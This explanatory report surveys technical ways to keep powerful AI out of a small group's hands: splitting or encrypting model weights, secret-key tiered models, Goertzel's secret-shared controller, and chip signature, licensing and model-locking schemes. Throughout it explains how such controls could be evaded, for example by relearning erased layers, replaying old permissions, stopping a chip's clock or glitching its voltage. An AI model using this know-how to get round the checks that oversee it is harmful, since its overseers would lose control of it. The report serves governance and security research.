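| Network | Part erased | Cost of full recovery | Cost of 80% recovery |
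| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (images) | Any one of seven layers | 39–44% | 8–22% |
| ResNet50 (images) | Any one of the parts tested | 34–36% | 1–8% |
| A3C (Atari games) | First layer | 66% | 57% |
| A3C | Largest layer | 33% | 20% |
| A3C | Output that estimates the score | 11% | 5% |
| Rainbow (Atari games) | Any one of the first three layers | 70–71% | 59–66% |
| Rainbow, attacker has the agent's stored experience | Any one of the first three layers | 39–52% | 26–35% |

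The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to relearn them. Making AlexNet's layers 50% wider or narrower made no significant difference. A3C's first layer has 8,192 weights, less than 1% of the network, but relearning it took twice as much training as relearning the largest layer, which has 93% of the weights. This may be because every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so erasing the first layer disrupts all of them. Position mattered much less in AlexNet and Rainbow, though, so "keep the early layers" is not yet a dependable rule.

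The Rainbow results show that training records need protection as well as weights. The agent learns from its own games, so an attacker without the records of those games has to generate new ones with a damaged agent. Completing the model took far less training when the attacker had the stored games.

Martic and colleagues conclude that full recovery often requires about 40% of the original training, which might be prohibitive for a model trained over months or years. They warn that faster methods probably exist. Their training schedules are another reason to distrust the figure for image classifiers. When retraining AlexNet, they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for the second time after 45,000 batches of data, or 37.5% of the original run. For ResNet50, they lowered it after 20,000 batches, or 33%. Both models recovered fully almost immediately after these reductions,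 whichever layer was missing, so the schedule may have affected how much retraining was needed more than the missing layer did. An attacker who lowered the learning rate earlier might have finished sooner.

Bob also has an easier attack than the one in the experiments. During normal operation he receives the output of Alice's layer, and if he knows the training data, he also knows its input. He can then train a replacement to copy that layer directly, without training through the whole network. This might take very little work if the first layer is simple. The paper mentions access to past activations as a topic for further study but does not test it.

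Even a hardness of 40% would stop only some adversaries. It could deter a thief with a small budget, but the leaders of an AI company already have the computers that trained the model. They might also settle for a partly recovered model, which took far less computation in the image experiments.

Alice and Bob's arrangement is also 2-of-2, so either can stop the model by refusing to take part or by losing their piece. A 3-of-5 arrangement, in which any three of five holders can run the model, requires duplicate pieces. Each pair of holders must lack one piece that the other three have, so there are ten pieces and each holder has six. Any three holders then have the complete model, but any two have nine of the ten pieces and need to relearn only the last. Secret sharing avoids this problem because two shares in a 3-of-5 scheme reveal nothing.

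### What has followed

The networks in these experiments had at most about 55 million weights, and none was a language model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a closely related design that lets many participants pool their computers to train and run a large model, with each holding only a section. The design's purpose is commercial. If nobody can take a full copy, the participants can charge for access and share the revenue.

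The design addresses an attack that the 2018 paper did not cover. Someone who stays in such a network may be given different sections over time, and could save each one until they had the whole model. The protocol therefore keeps changing the weights so that sections from different moments don't fit together, while the model behaves exactly as before. For example, one section could multiply its output by a secret number and the next could divide by it. Changing the number leaves the model's answer the same, but neither section then works with an older version of the other.

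This stops someone who collects sections over time, but not participants who together hold all the sections at the same moment, because those sections fit together. The protocol can make that harder by restricting each participant to one stage of the model, but then it has to detect when one person is posing as several participants.

### Giving each party a share of every number

Multi-party computation avoids the model completion problem because each party gets a secret share of every weight instead of a readable part of the model. The parties can add shared numbers as in the earlier example with 7 and 4, but a neural network also needs a vast number of multiplications, which take more work.

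A standard method uses random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose the parties want to multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 5, modulo 17, and have only shares of both. They also have shares of two random numbers, say 9 and 4, and of their product, 36, which is 2 modulo 17. Nobody knows any of these numbers. The parties then do the following:

- They subtract the random 9 from the weight and announce the result, −6, which is 11 modulo 17.
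- They subtract the random 4 from the input and announce the result, 1.
- They compute shares of 2 + (11 × 4) + (1 × 9) + (11 × 1) = 66, which is 15 modulo 17.

The answer is 3 × 5, which is correct. The two announced numbers reveal nothing about the secrets, because each is a secret masked by a random number that the parties never use again. In the last step, the parties only multiply hidden numbers by announced ones and add the results, which they can do with shares. Every multiplication of two secrets therefore uses up prepared random numbers and requires messages between the parties. Practical systems handle many multiplications at once to reduce the number of messages. Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which the parties have to approximate or compute with special protocols.

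Homomorphic encryption replaces the messages with heavy computation on one machine. Existing systems for language models can add and multiply encrypted numbers directly, and they approximate everything else with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, so after a limited number of multiplications the machine has to refresh it with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping.

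### What it costs now

Allen and colleagues' figure of five minutes per token for multi-party computation comes from PUMA, a 2023 system. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and protect AI services, cites PUMA as the first test on a model with 7 billion parameters. It adds that most tests use models no larger than BERT, a 2018 language model with at most a few hundred million parameters. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system, running a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors.

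Smaller models are much faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers, each with one graphics processor (GPU), ran one pass of BERT-large over 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds. During the pass, the servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of key material, which they had to prepare beforehand.

Homomorphic encryption has improved quickly. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on one Nvidia A100. This figure is the sum of separate timings for each component. Much of the gain comes from reusing calculations on earlier tokens, as ordinary language models do. Bootstrapping still takes more than half the time.

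Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers of the same model on one H100, a newer chip, in 366 seconds. That is the time to process a 128-token input once, so it isn't directly comparable to a time per generated token.

In most such systems, the user has to decrypt something after every token before the server can continue. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a method that keeps the whole process encrypted until the answer is complete. Kanpak and Unat tested it on GPT-2 small, a far smaller model with about 124 million parameters. On an H100, processing the prompt took 77 minutes, and each token then took 544 seconds.

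| System | Method | Model size (parameters) | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMA | Three-party computation | 7 billion | About 5 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee | Two-party computation | 7 billion | About 8 minutes per token |
| *FuseFSS* | Two-server computation | About 340 million | 3.0 seconds per pass over 128 tokens, excluding preparation |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 1.61 minutes per token |
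| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | 8 billion | 366 seconds per pass over 128 tokens |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption, including the choice of each token | About 124 million | 544 seconds per token, after the prompt |

At 1.61 minutes per token, a 200-token answer takes more than five hours. Further speedups are likely. For example, the *TurboFHE* framework (2026) automatically divides encrypted calculations among several GPUs. But frontier models are far larger than any in the table.

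The figures for homomorphic encryption also come from systems that solve a different problem. They hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. In the two 8-billion-parameter systems, the server holds the weights in readable form, and Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect them. A company's leaders could copy the model from such a server at any time.

Preventing the server from having a usable copy of the model would require encrypting the weights too. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) distinguishes between encrypted and readable weights and notes that the choice affects speed. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one, and most of a language model's computation is multiplication by weights. None of the times in the table shows how long a large model with encrypted weights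 would take to run.

Multi-party computation can hide the weights from each of the computers that run the model, but the published systems make assumptions that don't suit these adversaries. PUMA is secure only if all three parties follow the protocol and no two of them pool their shares. *Federated Inference* (2026), a design in which several organisations combine their models without revealing them, keeps the models secret even if all parties but one collude. But it still assumes that everyone follows the protocol, so it doesn't cover a party that deliberately corrupts the calculation. Distance is also an obstacle, because systems that exchange many messages work best between machines on the same local network, and key holders in nine countries would be on different continents.

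These protocols hide prompts as well as weights, so a holder may help answer a question without knowing what it is. Because every calculation needs the holder's participation, the holder can withhold consent, but then has no basis for deciding when to do so. A design meant to prevent misuse would have to show the holders the prompt, or at least the result of some check on it, while still hiding the weights.

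The protocol also helps only if the company runs it, as *From Models to Services* says of every cryptographic method it covers. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested trusted hardware on models of up to 70 billion parameters, also considers such hardware the only practical protection for now.

### Releasing most of a model and keeping back a small part

If protecting every weight is too slow, one could protect only a small part that the rest of the model needs. In 2024, researchers connected with the Sentient Foundation proposed a format called OML ("open, monetizable and loyal"). Users would download the model, but it would work properly only on inputs that came with a permission code from its owner. The full version needs software that people can run but can't reverse-engineer, and nobody knows how to make that efficiently for a large model.

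The first practical version therefore used fingerprints. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to secret questions, then asks them of any service suspected of using the model without permission. Users might remove the fingerprints with further training, or find them by comparing several copies. A group that runs the model in private never has to answer the owner's questions, so fingerprints may help an owner collect fees from a public service but are little use against the secret misuse described earlier.

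*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to publish all of a model's weights but keep their correct arrangement secret. These "tiered language models" behave like ordinary, limited models when run as published. A secret key lists pairs of components in different layers to swap. The swaps involve about 5% of the weights and give the model additional abilities.

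A developer has to train the model to work in both arrangements from the beginning, because swapping components in a finished model breaks it. The developer first trains both arrangements on ordinary text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public arrangement learns to rely on the other 95%. The developer then trains the keyed arrangement on restricted material, adjusting only the swappable weights and penalising any change in the public arrangement's behaviour.

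The researchers built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. They taught the smaller model 400 invented biographies, and it recalled every fact with the key and none without it. In separate experiments, the larger model learned Spanish and learned to follow instructions, both only in the keyed arrangement. Training the keyed arrangement can add as little as 5% to the computation.

They also tried three attacks on the biographies. In the first, the attacker trained the public model on half of the biographies, but the model still recalled nothing from the other half. In the second, the attacker knew part of the key, but recall stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90% of it. The third attack looked for statistical traces in the weights. It could partly identify which components the key moves, but not where the key moves them. This design resists attack better than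 earlier ones in which a password in the prompt unlocked the hidden abilities, because a little extra training was often enough to bypass the password.

The biography test is easy for the defence, however, because nobody can work out an invented person's salary from other people's salaries, so an attacker gains nothing from related material. Most dangerous skills are more like Spanish, which anyone with Spanish text can teach to a model. In the biography test, the public model learned the attacker's half of the biographies about as quickly as an ordinary model did, so the lock didn't make it harder to reteach the model from outside data. El Feghali and colleagues used harmless stand-ins because models this small have no dangerous abilities to hide. They offer no proof of security and say that a well-resourced attacker could search for the arrangement more cleverly.

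The key itself is the larger problem for preventing small-group misuse. The key for the 650-million-parameter model fits in 13 kilobytes, and the researchers estimate 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, so several bodies could easily hold it as secret shares. But once they combined the shares to run the model, anyone who copied the key could unlock every published copy, and nobody could recall those copies. The developer also needs the key during training. The design can therefore give authorised users access that the public lacks, but it doesn't by itself limit the developer's own leadership.

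### Goertzel's cryptographic laterality

Ben Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes "cryptographic laterality", which would keep the essential part divided even while it is in use. Goertzel works on SingularityNET, a project to build AI on a network of computers that no single party owns. He wants the network to be open, but worries that someone could copy a piece of it, remove its beneficial goals and build a dangerous AI.

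Goertzel's AI system, Hyperon, relies partly on explicit logical reasoning. At each point it could take a huge number of steps, and choosing a useful one is the hard part. A controller makes this choice, and it learns how from the system's past reasoning. The part Goertzel wants to protect is a controller trained on many fields, including biology, finance and software, which he expects to do much better than one trained on a single field.

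The network would split the controller into secret shares held by many computers, called nodes, and would never store it in one place. The nodes would use multi-party computation to choose each important step. The node doing the reasoning would receive only a narrow instruction, such as which premise to look up, how to combine two conclusions, or whether to refuse the task. Most of the reasoning would run at normal speed outside the controller. If the small controller were essential, this would avoid most of the slowdown from running an entire model on shares.

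Goertzel states the security goal as a condition on three quantities. Let C be the ability of the live network at dangerous tasks, and D the level at which a system could contribute to a catastrophe. Let F be the greatest ability that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could get from everything they can steal or reconstruct, including public code, logs, captured nodes and imitations of the controller. The network should satisfy

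F < D < C

so that the whole network is above the danger level and everything stealable is below it.

A chain of reasoning that passes through fifty nodes doesn't meet this condition if one of them could have done all the reasoning. Goertzel therefore requires what he calls essential laterality of at least *k*. In his wording, removing any set of fewer than *k* essential nodes should make the conclusion unlikely. Taken literally, this would make the network very fragile, because losing a single essential node would be enough to stop it. For his purpose, he seems to need a different condition: that no group of fewer than *k* nodes can reach the conclusion by itself.

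The number and type of nodes that must cooperate would depend on the task. A question involving biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of trusted nodes from each field, as well as independent validators and a governance body. A harmless question might need no quorum. Goertzel says the same group of nodes should be needed both to produce an answer and to unlock it.

One weakness of this rule is that people who know enough to complete a task may not be good judges of whether to allow it. For example, a group of weapons scientists may be well qualified to solve a problem but be the wrong people to approve the work. The rule also depends on classifying tasks correctly, because an attacker could divide a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless and need only a small quorum.

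The design has four layers:

- A public layer contains open code, public knowledge and ordinary reasoning rules.
- A local layer contains each node's private data and its judgments about which other nodes to trust.
- A thin control layer holds the secret-shared controller, and is the only one that needs heavy cryptography.
- A governance layer keeps records of quorums, replaces shares, revokes permissions and refers the most dangerous tasks to people.

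Goertzel acknowledges several weaknesses. He regards imitation as the main remaining attack, in which someone watches the controller's instructions for long enough to train a copy. To counter this, he would limit and monitor queries, and make the controller depend on information that keeps changing, so that a copy soon becomes outdated. An attacker could also create fake nodes to fill a quorum, so the network needs a reliable system of identity and reputation. A single debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form could destroy the protection. The network would also lack the property he wants in its early period, before the controller has learned much that an outsider would struggle to reproduce.

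He also admits that a properly authorised quorum could use the network for harm, and that multi-party computation does nothing to prevent this. This matters more than its place in his list suggests, because his condition requires the live network to be above the danger level, so whoever can assemble a quorum controls a system that could contribute to a catastrophe. The design makes it harder for outsiders to steal that ability. To restrain insiders, it relies on screening, refusal rules and forms of decentralised governance that he says still have to be made to work.

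Goertzel reports no working version of the protected controller and no tests of it. He says work on the mathematics has just begun, and his colleagues are still debugging and scaling up the network the controller would run on. The proposal also assumes that some of the best ways to reason are hard to copy, so that using one makes the system only slightly less capable. He argues for this but gives no measurements. An attacker might not need the controller if another capable AI model could choose the reasoning steps well enough.

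Testing can't fully establish his condition either, because F covers every possible attack. Martic and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much simpler measure, because each new retraining method could only lower their estimate of security. Researchers could still learn a good deal before AGI exists by training a small controller across several fields, giving attackers the public layers and a realistic number of the controller's instructions, and measuring the resources they need to match it.

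## Could AI chips be made to need signatures from several independent bodies?

Someone with a complete copy of a model still needs computers to run it. Several proposals therefore divide control of the chips rather than the weights. The chips would stop working unless outside bodies kept sending them signed permission. Checking a signature takes very little computation, so this avoids the slowdown that makes multi-party computation impractical for large models. The main difficulty is that the owner has the chip and can try to disable the part that checks signatures.

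### Buterin's weekly signature

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, sketched one version of this idea in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He was answering critics who thought strong AI might arrive within a few years, too soon for the defensive technologies he favours. His first choice of regulation is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years, to give humanity time to prepare.

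To make this possible, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies must have no military affiliation. Consumer devices would be exempt. The essay covers all this in a few sentences and specifies no protocol, but a weekly cycle could work like this:

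1. The three bodies agree on a message such as "covered chips may run during week 41 of 2026". It names no owner, place or device. Each body signs it with its own private key.
2. The bodies publish the message and the signatures. Any data centre can download them and pass them to its chips.
3. Each chip holds the three public keys. It checks all three signatures and confirms that the message is for the current week.
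4. If the checks succeed, the chip runs for another week. Otherwise, it stops when the current week ends.

The hardest part is making the chip reject old messages. James Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, solves this for a different design by having the chip generate a new random number for each permission request. The signer includes that number in the reply, so an old reply contains the wrong number. But each reply works on only one device. A single message for every chip in the world can't include a different random number for each, so the chip has to keep track of the date instead. An owner who could stop the chip's clock could use the same message forever.

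Counting messages could only partly replace a clock. The chip could store the number of the last weekly message it accepted, reject messages with that number or a lower one, and allow a week's worth of computation per message. But an owner could leave some chips switched off for a year, save the year's 52 messages, and use them one at a time after a pause began. The scheme therefore needs a clock that keeps running inside tamper-resistant hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists secure clocks and power sources among the components for mechanisms of this kind.

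Buterin also suggests an optional check that the signatures are public. Suppose the three bodies announce a pause but secretly sign the next message and give it to one army. That army's chips would run while everyone else's stood idle. To prevent this, the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. The bodies could then help the army only by publishing a message that anyone could use. Such a proof can be short, so the chip would not need to process the whole blockchain. However, the chip receives only what its owner passes on, and the essay does not explain how it would distinguish the real blockchain from a private imitation.

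### When one body refuses

If one body refuses to sign, every covered chip in the world stops when the current week ends. An advantage is that nobody has to send a stop command, which, as Petrie points out, can't reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, shielded and offline. But if the body changes its mind just after signing, the chips run for almost another week, so the scheme is too slow to stop an attack that takes hours.

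Any of the three bodies could also keep the industry's chips switched off indefinitely, either by withholding its signature to win concessions or by losing its key. As in the earlier 3-of-3 example, requiring everyone's consent makes abuse unlikely but blockages common.

A signer might even benefit from a shutdown. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that in a related system, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign and stop everyone else's. The same tactic would work against Buterin's scheme if the state controlled one of the three bodies.

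### Why everyone gets the same signature

Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety laws. Universal signatures make such exemptions difficult, because any published message that keeps an army's chips running also works for its rivals, universities and hospitals. With a legal order to shut down, a government can always add another exception.

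This limits what the signers can do, but it does little to stop a single misuser. In a normal week all three bodies sign, and a chief executive planning a coup or a government that has just seized a data centre gets the same valid message as a hospital. To stop the executive or the government, one of the bodies would have to shut down AI hardware worldwide.

The bodies might withhold their signatures and stop the chips worldwide to halt a runaway superintelligence, which is the danger Buterin had in mind. They would be much less likely to do so on a suspicion that one company was giving its chief executive unrestricted access to its AI. A worldwide stop could help against plotters who had replaced their soldiers and officials with AI in data centres, because the plotters would need people again, but not if their robots carried their own chips that were exempt from the signature requirement.

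Buterin also calls the scheme a stopgap. He expects that in about five years, a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

### Permission for one chip at a time

To stop one misuser without stopping everyone else, the signers must be able to control chips separately. Offline licensing allows this by giving each chip its own permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could install through firmware, the basic software built into a device.

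A regulator signs each licence, which contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the identity matches its own, and the number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. It then counts down the allowance as it works, and stops at zero. An example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

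Owners might try to save up licences, as they could with Buterin's weekly messages. The regulator could therefore demand an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing it more. The chip also needs memory that its owner can't rewrite, to record which licences it has used. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory, so each licence might have to last a long time. The regulator would then take longer to cut off someone misusing the chip.

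Petrie designed the system to enforce US export controls by making smuggled chips useless once their licences ran out. The signers could use the same power against misuse by small groups. If a government seized a data centre, they could stop licensing the chips there without affecting chips elsewhere. They could do the same to a company whose leaders had taken a model for themselves, if they found out in time. The 2024 design can also require several regulators to sign each licence, for example two thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key is not enough to issue licences.

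Petrie's 2025 design is harder to remove, because it puts thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit checks its own licences and controls a simple but necessary operation, such as directing data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip around them. Ten thousand circuits would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

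However, every circuit needs its own licence. With a million chips, a thousand circuits per chip and two licences per circuit each day, the signers would have to issue two billion licences a day. Computers would do the signing, and officials could decide only which chips were on the list. Someone who took over the signing computers at enough of the bodies could therefore license any chip without the officials' approval.

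### The power to favour someone

Selective permission gives the signers the power that Buterin wanted to keep from them. They could cut off a political opponent's chips, or keep licensing an ally who was misusing AI. How easily they could do either depends on how many signatures a licence needs.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider several rules for how many governments must license a chip. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, they must all refuse before a chip stops. This protects owners from one hostile government, but a government that misuses AI can license its own chips indefinitely. If every government must sign, no government can license its own chips alone, but any of them can switch off anyone's chips. A majority rule avoids both problems, although any majority that cooperates can choose who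 uses AI.

Publicity would make favouritism harder to hide. Petrie and colleagues want signers to be able to prove how they have used their power. A signer can prove that it issued a licence by showing it, but proving that it did not issue one is harder. Buterin's proof of publication could help here too, because if chips accepted only licences that had appeared on a public ledger, anyone could look through the complete list.

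### Rules inside the hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let chips enforce general rules as well as check licences. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the proposal. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor", which could read all data entering and leaving the chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

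The guarantee processor could, for example, limit the total computation used to train a model, or stop training if the model failed a safety test. It could also require several states to sign a request for a particular training run. That would be a narrower version of Buterin's scheme, because the states could refuse one dangerous project without stopping everything else.

A general rule is a compromise between universal and selective permission. It applies to everyone, so its makers can't easily single out one user, but it can still allow harmless work and block dangerous work. This is possible only if the two look different inside the chip. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes they don't, as in the earlier example of searching software for weaknesses. A request for advice on winning over generals would probably be just as ambiguous.

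Developers could also divide a large system into smaller networks, each within the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. The guarantee processor might not detect that the networks belonged together. Petrie and colleagues expect splitting the system to make it less capable, so regulators could partly compensate by setting lower limits.

### Locking a model to approved chips

Model locking restricts one model and leaves the chips free for other work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for a worldwide "pause button". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes the similar idea of models that can run only on specific hardware, so a thief who obtains the weights can't easily use them.

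With FlexHEG, a device could encrypt a model's weights before sending them, so that only one other approved device could decrypt them. The receiving device could also be set to run the model only with certain safeguards. This would, in effect, extend the secure weight module described earlier to a network of machines.

Of the designs here, this one most directly targets a company's leadership. If outside bodies had to approve each new device and each removal of a safeguard, the leaders could not set up a private, unrestricted copy of the model. But as with the secure weight module, the lock would have to apply from the start of training.

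Model locking also needs stronger hardware than an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to break into only one device to extract a model, but would need to compromise many chips to evade limits on training. An off-switch may still be useful even if attackers can defeat it slowly, one chip at a time. If each chip took a specialist one day, unlocking 10,000 chips would take 27 years of work. But if a specialist could extract a locked model's weights in a day, the lock would provide very little protection.

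### Who may change the rules

Requiring signatures from three independent bodies would not help much if someone else could replace their keys. Buterin does not say who, if anyone, could do so. Permanent keys would leave no way to replace a body that had dissolved or lost its key. If a software update could change the keys, whoever signed the updates could override all three bodies.

In the firmware version of offline licensing, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any newer firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore remove the need for the regulator's signature, and so could a government with enough power over the manufacturer. Petrie's later design avoids this by building the public keys into the circuits, where nobody can change them after production.

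FlexHEG is meant to have rules that can change, and Aarne and Petrie propose a procedure for changing them. In their basic version, a few major states or groups of states act as approvers, and all of them must sign every change. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, so owners can't keep using an old one. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones, which prevents a single state from shutting down every chip.

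The extensions create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all the approvers agree to a stricter rule, but enough of them to extend the old rules secretly do so for their own data centres. The chips there have no way of knowing that a stricter rule exists. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies:

- An extension could need more signatures, but then fewer states could block it and threaten a shutdown.
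- Chips could report which rules they are using, but a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.
- Each approver's signing key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and can't produce two conflicting versions. Nobody has worked out the details.

They also consider letting a large majority change the rules, so that no approver has a veto. They expect powerful states to insist on a veto, because such a state might worry that the others would pass a rule to slow down its chips. But if every approver has one, the state least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be.

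A fallback set of rules could make these disputes less dangerous by limiting the harm from a refusal to sign. When a device's current rules expired, the fallback would still let small groups of chips do any computation, and larger groups run models that had already been approved. However, the fallback would have to be very reliable, because it would be hard to make owners install a correction if someone found a mistake in it.

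| Design | What a permission covers | Can it stop one misuser? | Who can change the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buterin's weekly signature | Every covered chip in the world | Only by stopping everyone | Not specified |
| Offline licence in firmware | One chip, for a set amount of use | Yes | The manufacturer |
| Embedded off-switch | One security circuit on one chip | Yes | Nobody, once the chip exists |
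| FlexHEG | All devices, one device or one training run, depending on the rule | Yes, by refusing a licence or if the misuse breaks a rule | All approvers, or a large majority |
| Model locking | One model on approved devices | Yes, if no unlocked copy exists | Whoever approves the devices |

### Would the hardware resist its owner?

Most of this is still theoretical. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated both hardware-enabled mechanisms and hardware-specific models "low" in technological readiness, a category for ideas that have no working prototypes and still have important parts undefined. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) does mention one FlexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use in detail. Such measurements can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but they don't stop that work.

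Trusted hardware already on sale has a poor record against attackers with physical access. Besides the attacks on memory connections described earlier, Petrie and Aarne explain that an attacker can load altered firmware and briefly disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it verifies the signature. A chip without protection against this can wrongly accept the firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because manufacturers don't appear to have leading outside experts try to break their designs. Correcting a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

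Better protection exists for small processors that handle cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But an enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out a great deal of heat without giving an attacker a way in. The secure weight module, which would face the same problem, ranked eighth in importance among the priorities of the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted.

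Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival groups of countries could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, so that buyers need not trust a single manufacturer. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. The groups would still have to agree on the mechanism that compares the outputs and on the enclosure around it, although they could put one group's enclosure inside the other's.

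Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 0.1% chance of catching a single sabotaged device, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000, and a chance above 99.99% of catching at least one of 10,000. Random inspection therefore protects an off-switch much better than it protects a locked model.

### The chips already in use

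A new mechanism does not affect chips made without it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs. Based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report came out in 2025, the transition would end between about 2029 and 2033. Changing the firmware or replacing a part such as the network card would be faster, but probably less secure.

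Buterin's target of 90 to 99% depends on the same replacement. If only half the world's computing power were in covered chips, a refusal to sign could cut the total by only half. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If every new chip had contained the mechanism from the start of that period, older chips would make up at most 10% of the total after two years and 1% by 2030, which would be enough for the cut Buterin wants. But each year the mechanism is delayed, the same growth adds more unrestricted chips.

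### Training spread over many sites

Regulators have found AI chips attractive to control partly because developers trained large models in huge, visible data centres. The chips in a training run had to exchange data constantly, so they needed to be close together with very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that reduce this communication by a factor of a thousand or more. In one, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites only occasionally combine what their copies have learned.

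Large companies can use such methods to connect several data centres. Google, for example, has a group of them in Iowa and Nebraska, about 100 kilometres apart. Volunteers and smaller firms can also pool computers around the world, as Prime Intellect did to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues suggest that more groups will be able to produce models this way, though perhaps not the most advanced ones. Their open questions include how well these models perform and how far the methods can scale.

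Every chip covered by Buterin's scheme needs the weekly signature wherever it is, so spreading a training run over many sites would not by itself defeat the scheme. But during a pause, someone could combine thousands of chips that are exempt or older than the mechanism, without building a data centre that inspectors would notice. FlexHEG's fallback rules have a similar weakness. They would allow small groups of chips to do any computation, on the assumption that slow connections between groups prevent them from working together on something large. Low-communication training makes that assumption less safe.

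## Can votes and rules on a public ledger govern a powerful AI system?

The chip designs don't specify how the signers should decide when to give permission. One idea is to decide by votes and fixed rules on a distributed ledger, where nobody can secretly change the rules or miscount the votes. Kristen Carlson, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, proposed an early and very broad version in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019).

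### Carlson's eleven axioms

Carlson took published lists of ways in which AI could become dangerous, asked what would prevent each one, and arrived at eleven measures, which the paper calls axioms. Together they would work roughly like this:

- Developers license important AI technology to one another, and the ledger verifies the identity of anyone who asks for access.
- The ledger stores the values that an AI must follow, including a ban on force and fraud, and the AI derives its decisions from them.
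- Every important piece of hardware and software has its own identity code and a description of its correct settings, so that other components can detect a faulty or altered one and shut it down.
- The ledger keeps an audit trail of who used each component.
- The most important code sits in programs that no single party controls. Smart contracts enforce the licences, and petitions on the ledger can automatically cut a misbehaving AI off from resources.

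The access rules are the most relevant to small-group misuse. A smart contract could release a critical algorithm, such as one that lets an AI reprogram itself, only if two thirds or all of its signatories consent. Carlson compares this to a system in which nobody has all the nuclear launch codes. The signatories might be the supporters of the Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 guidelines that 1,273 AI workers had signed. Two thirds of that group is 849 people, far too many to plot in secret. If the contract required unanimity, any one of the 1,273 could block a release.

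Carlson would also separate permission to use the code from permission to change it. This matters because a plotter would have to change the code to give a model a hidden loyalty.

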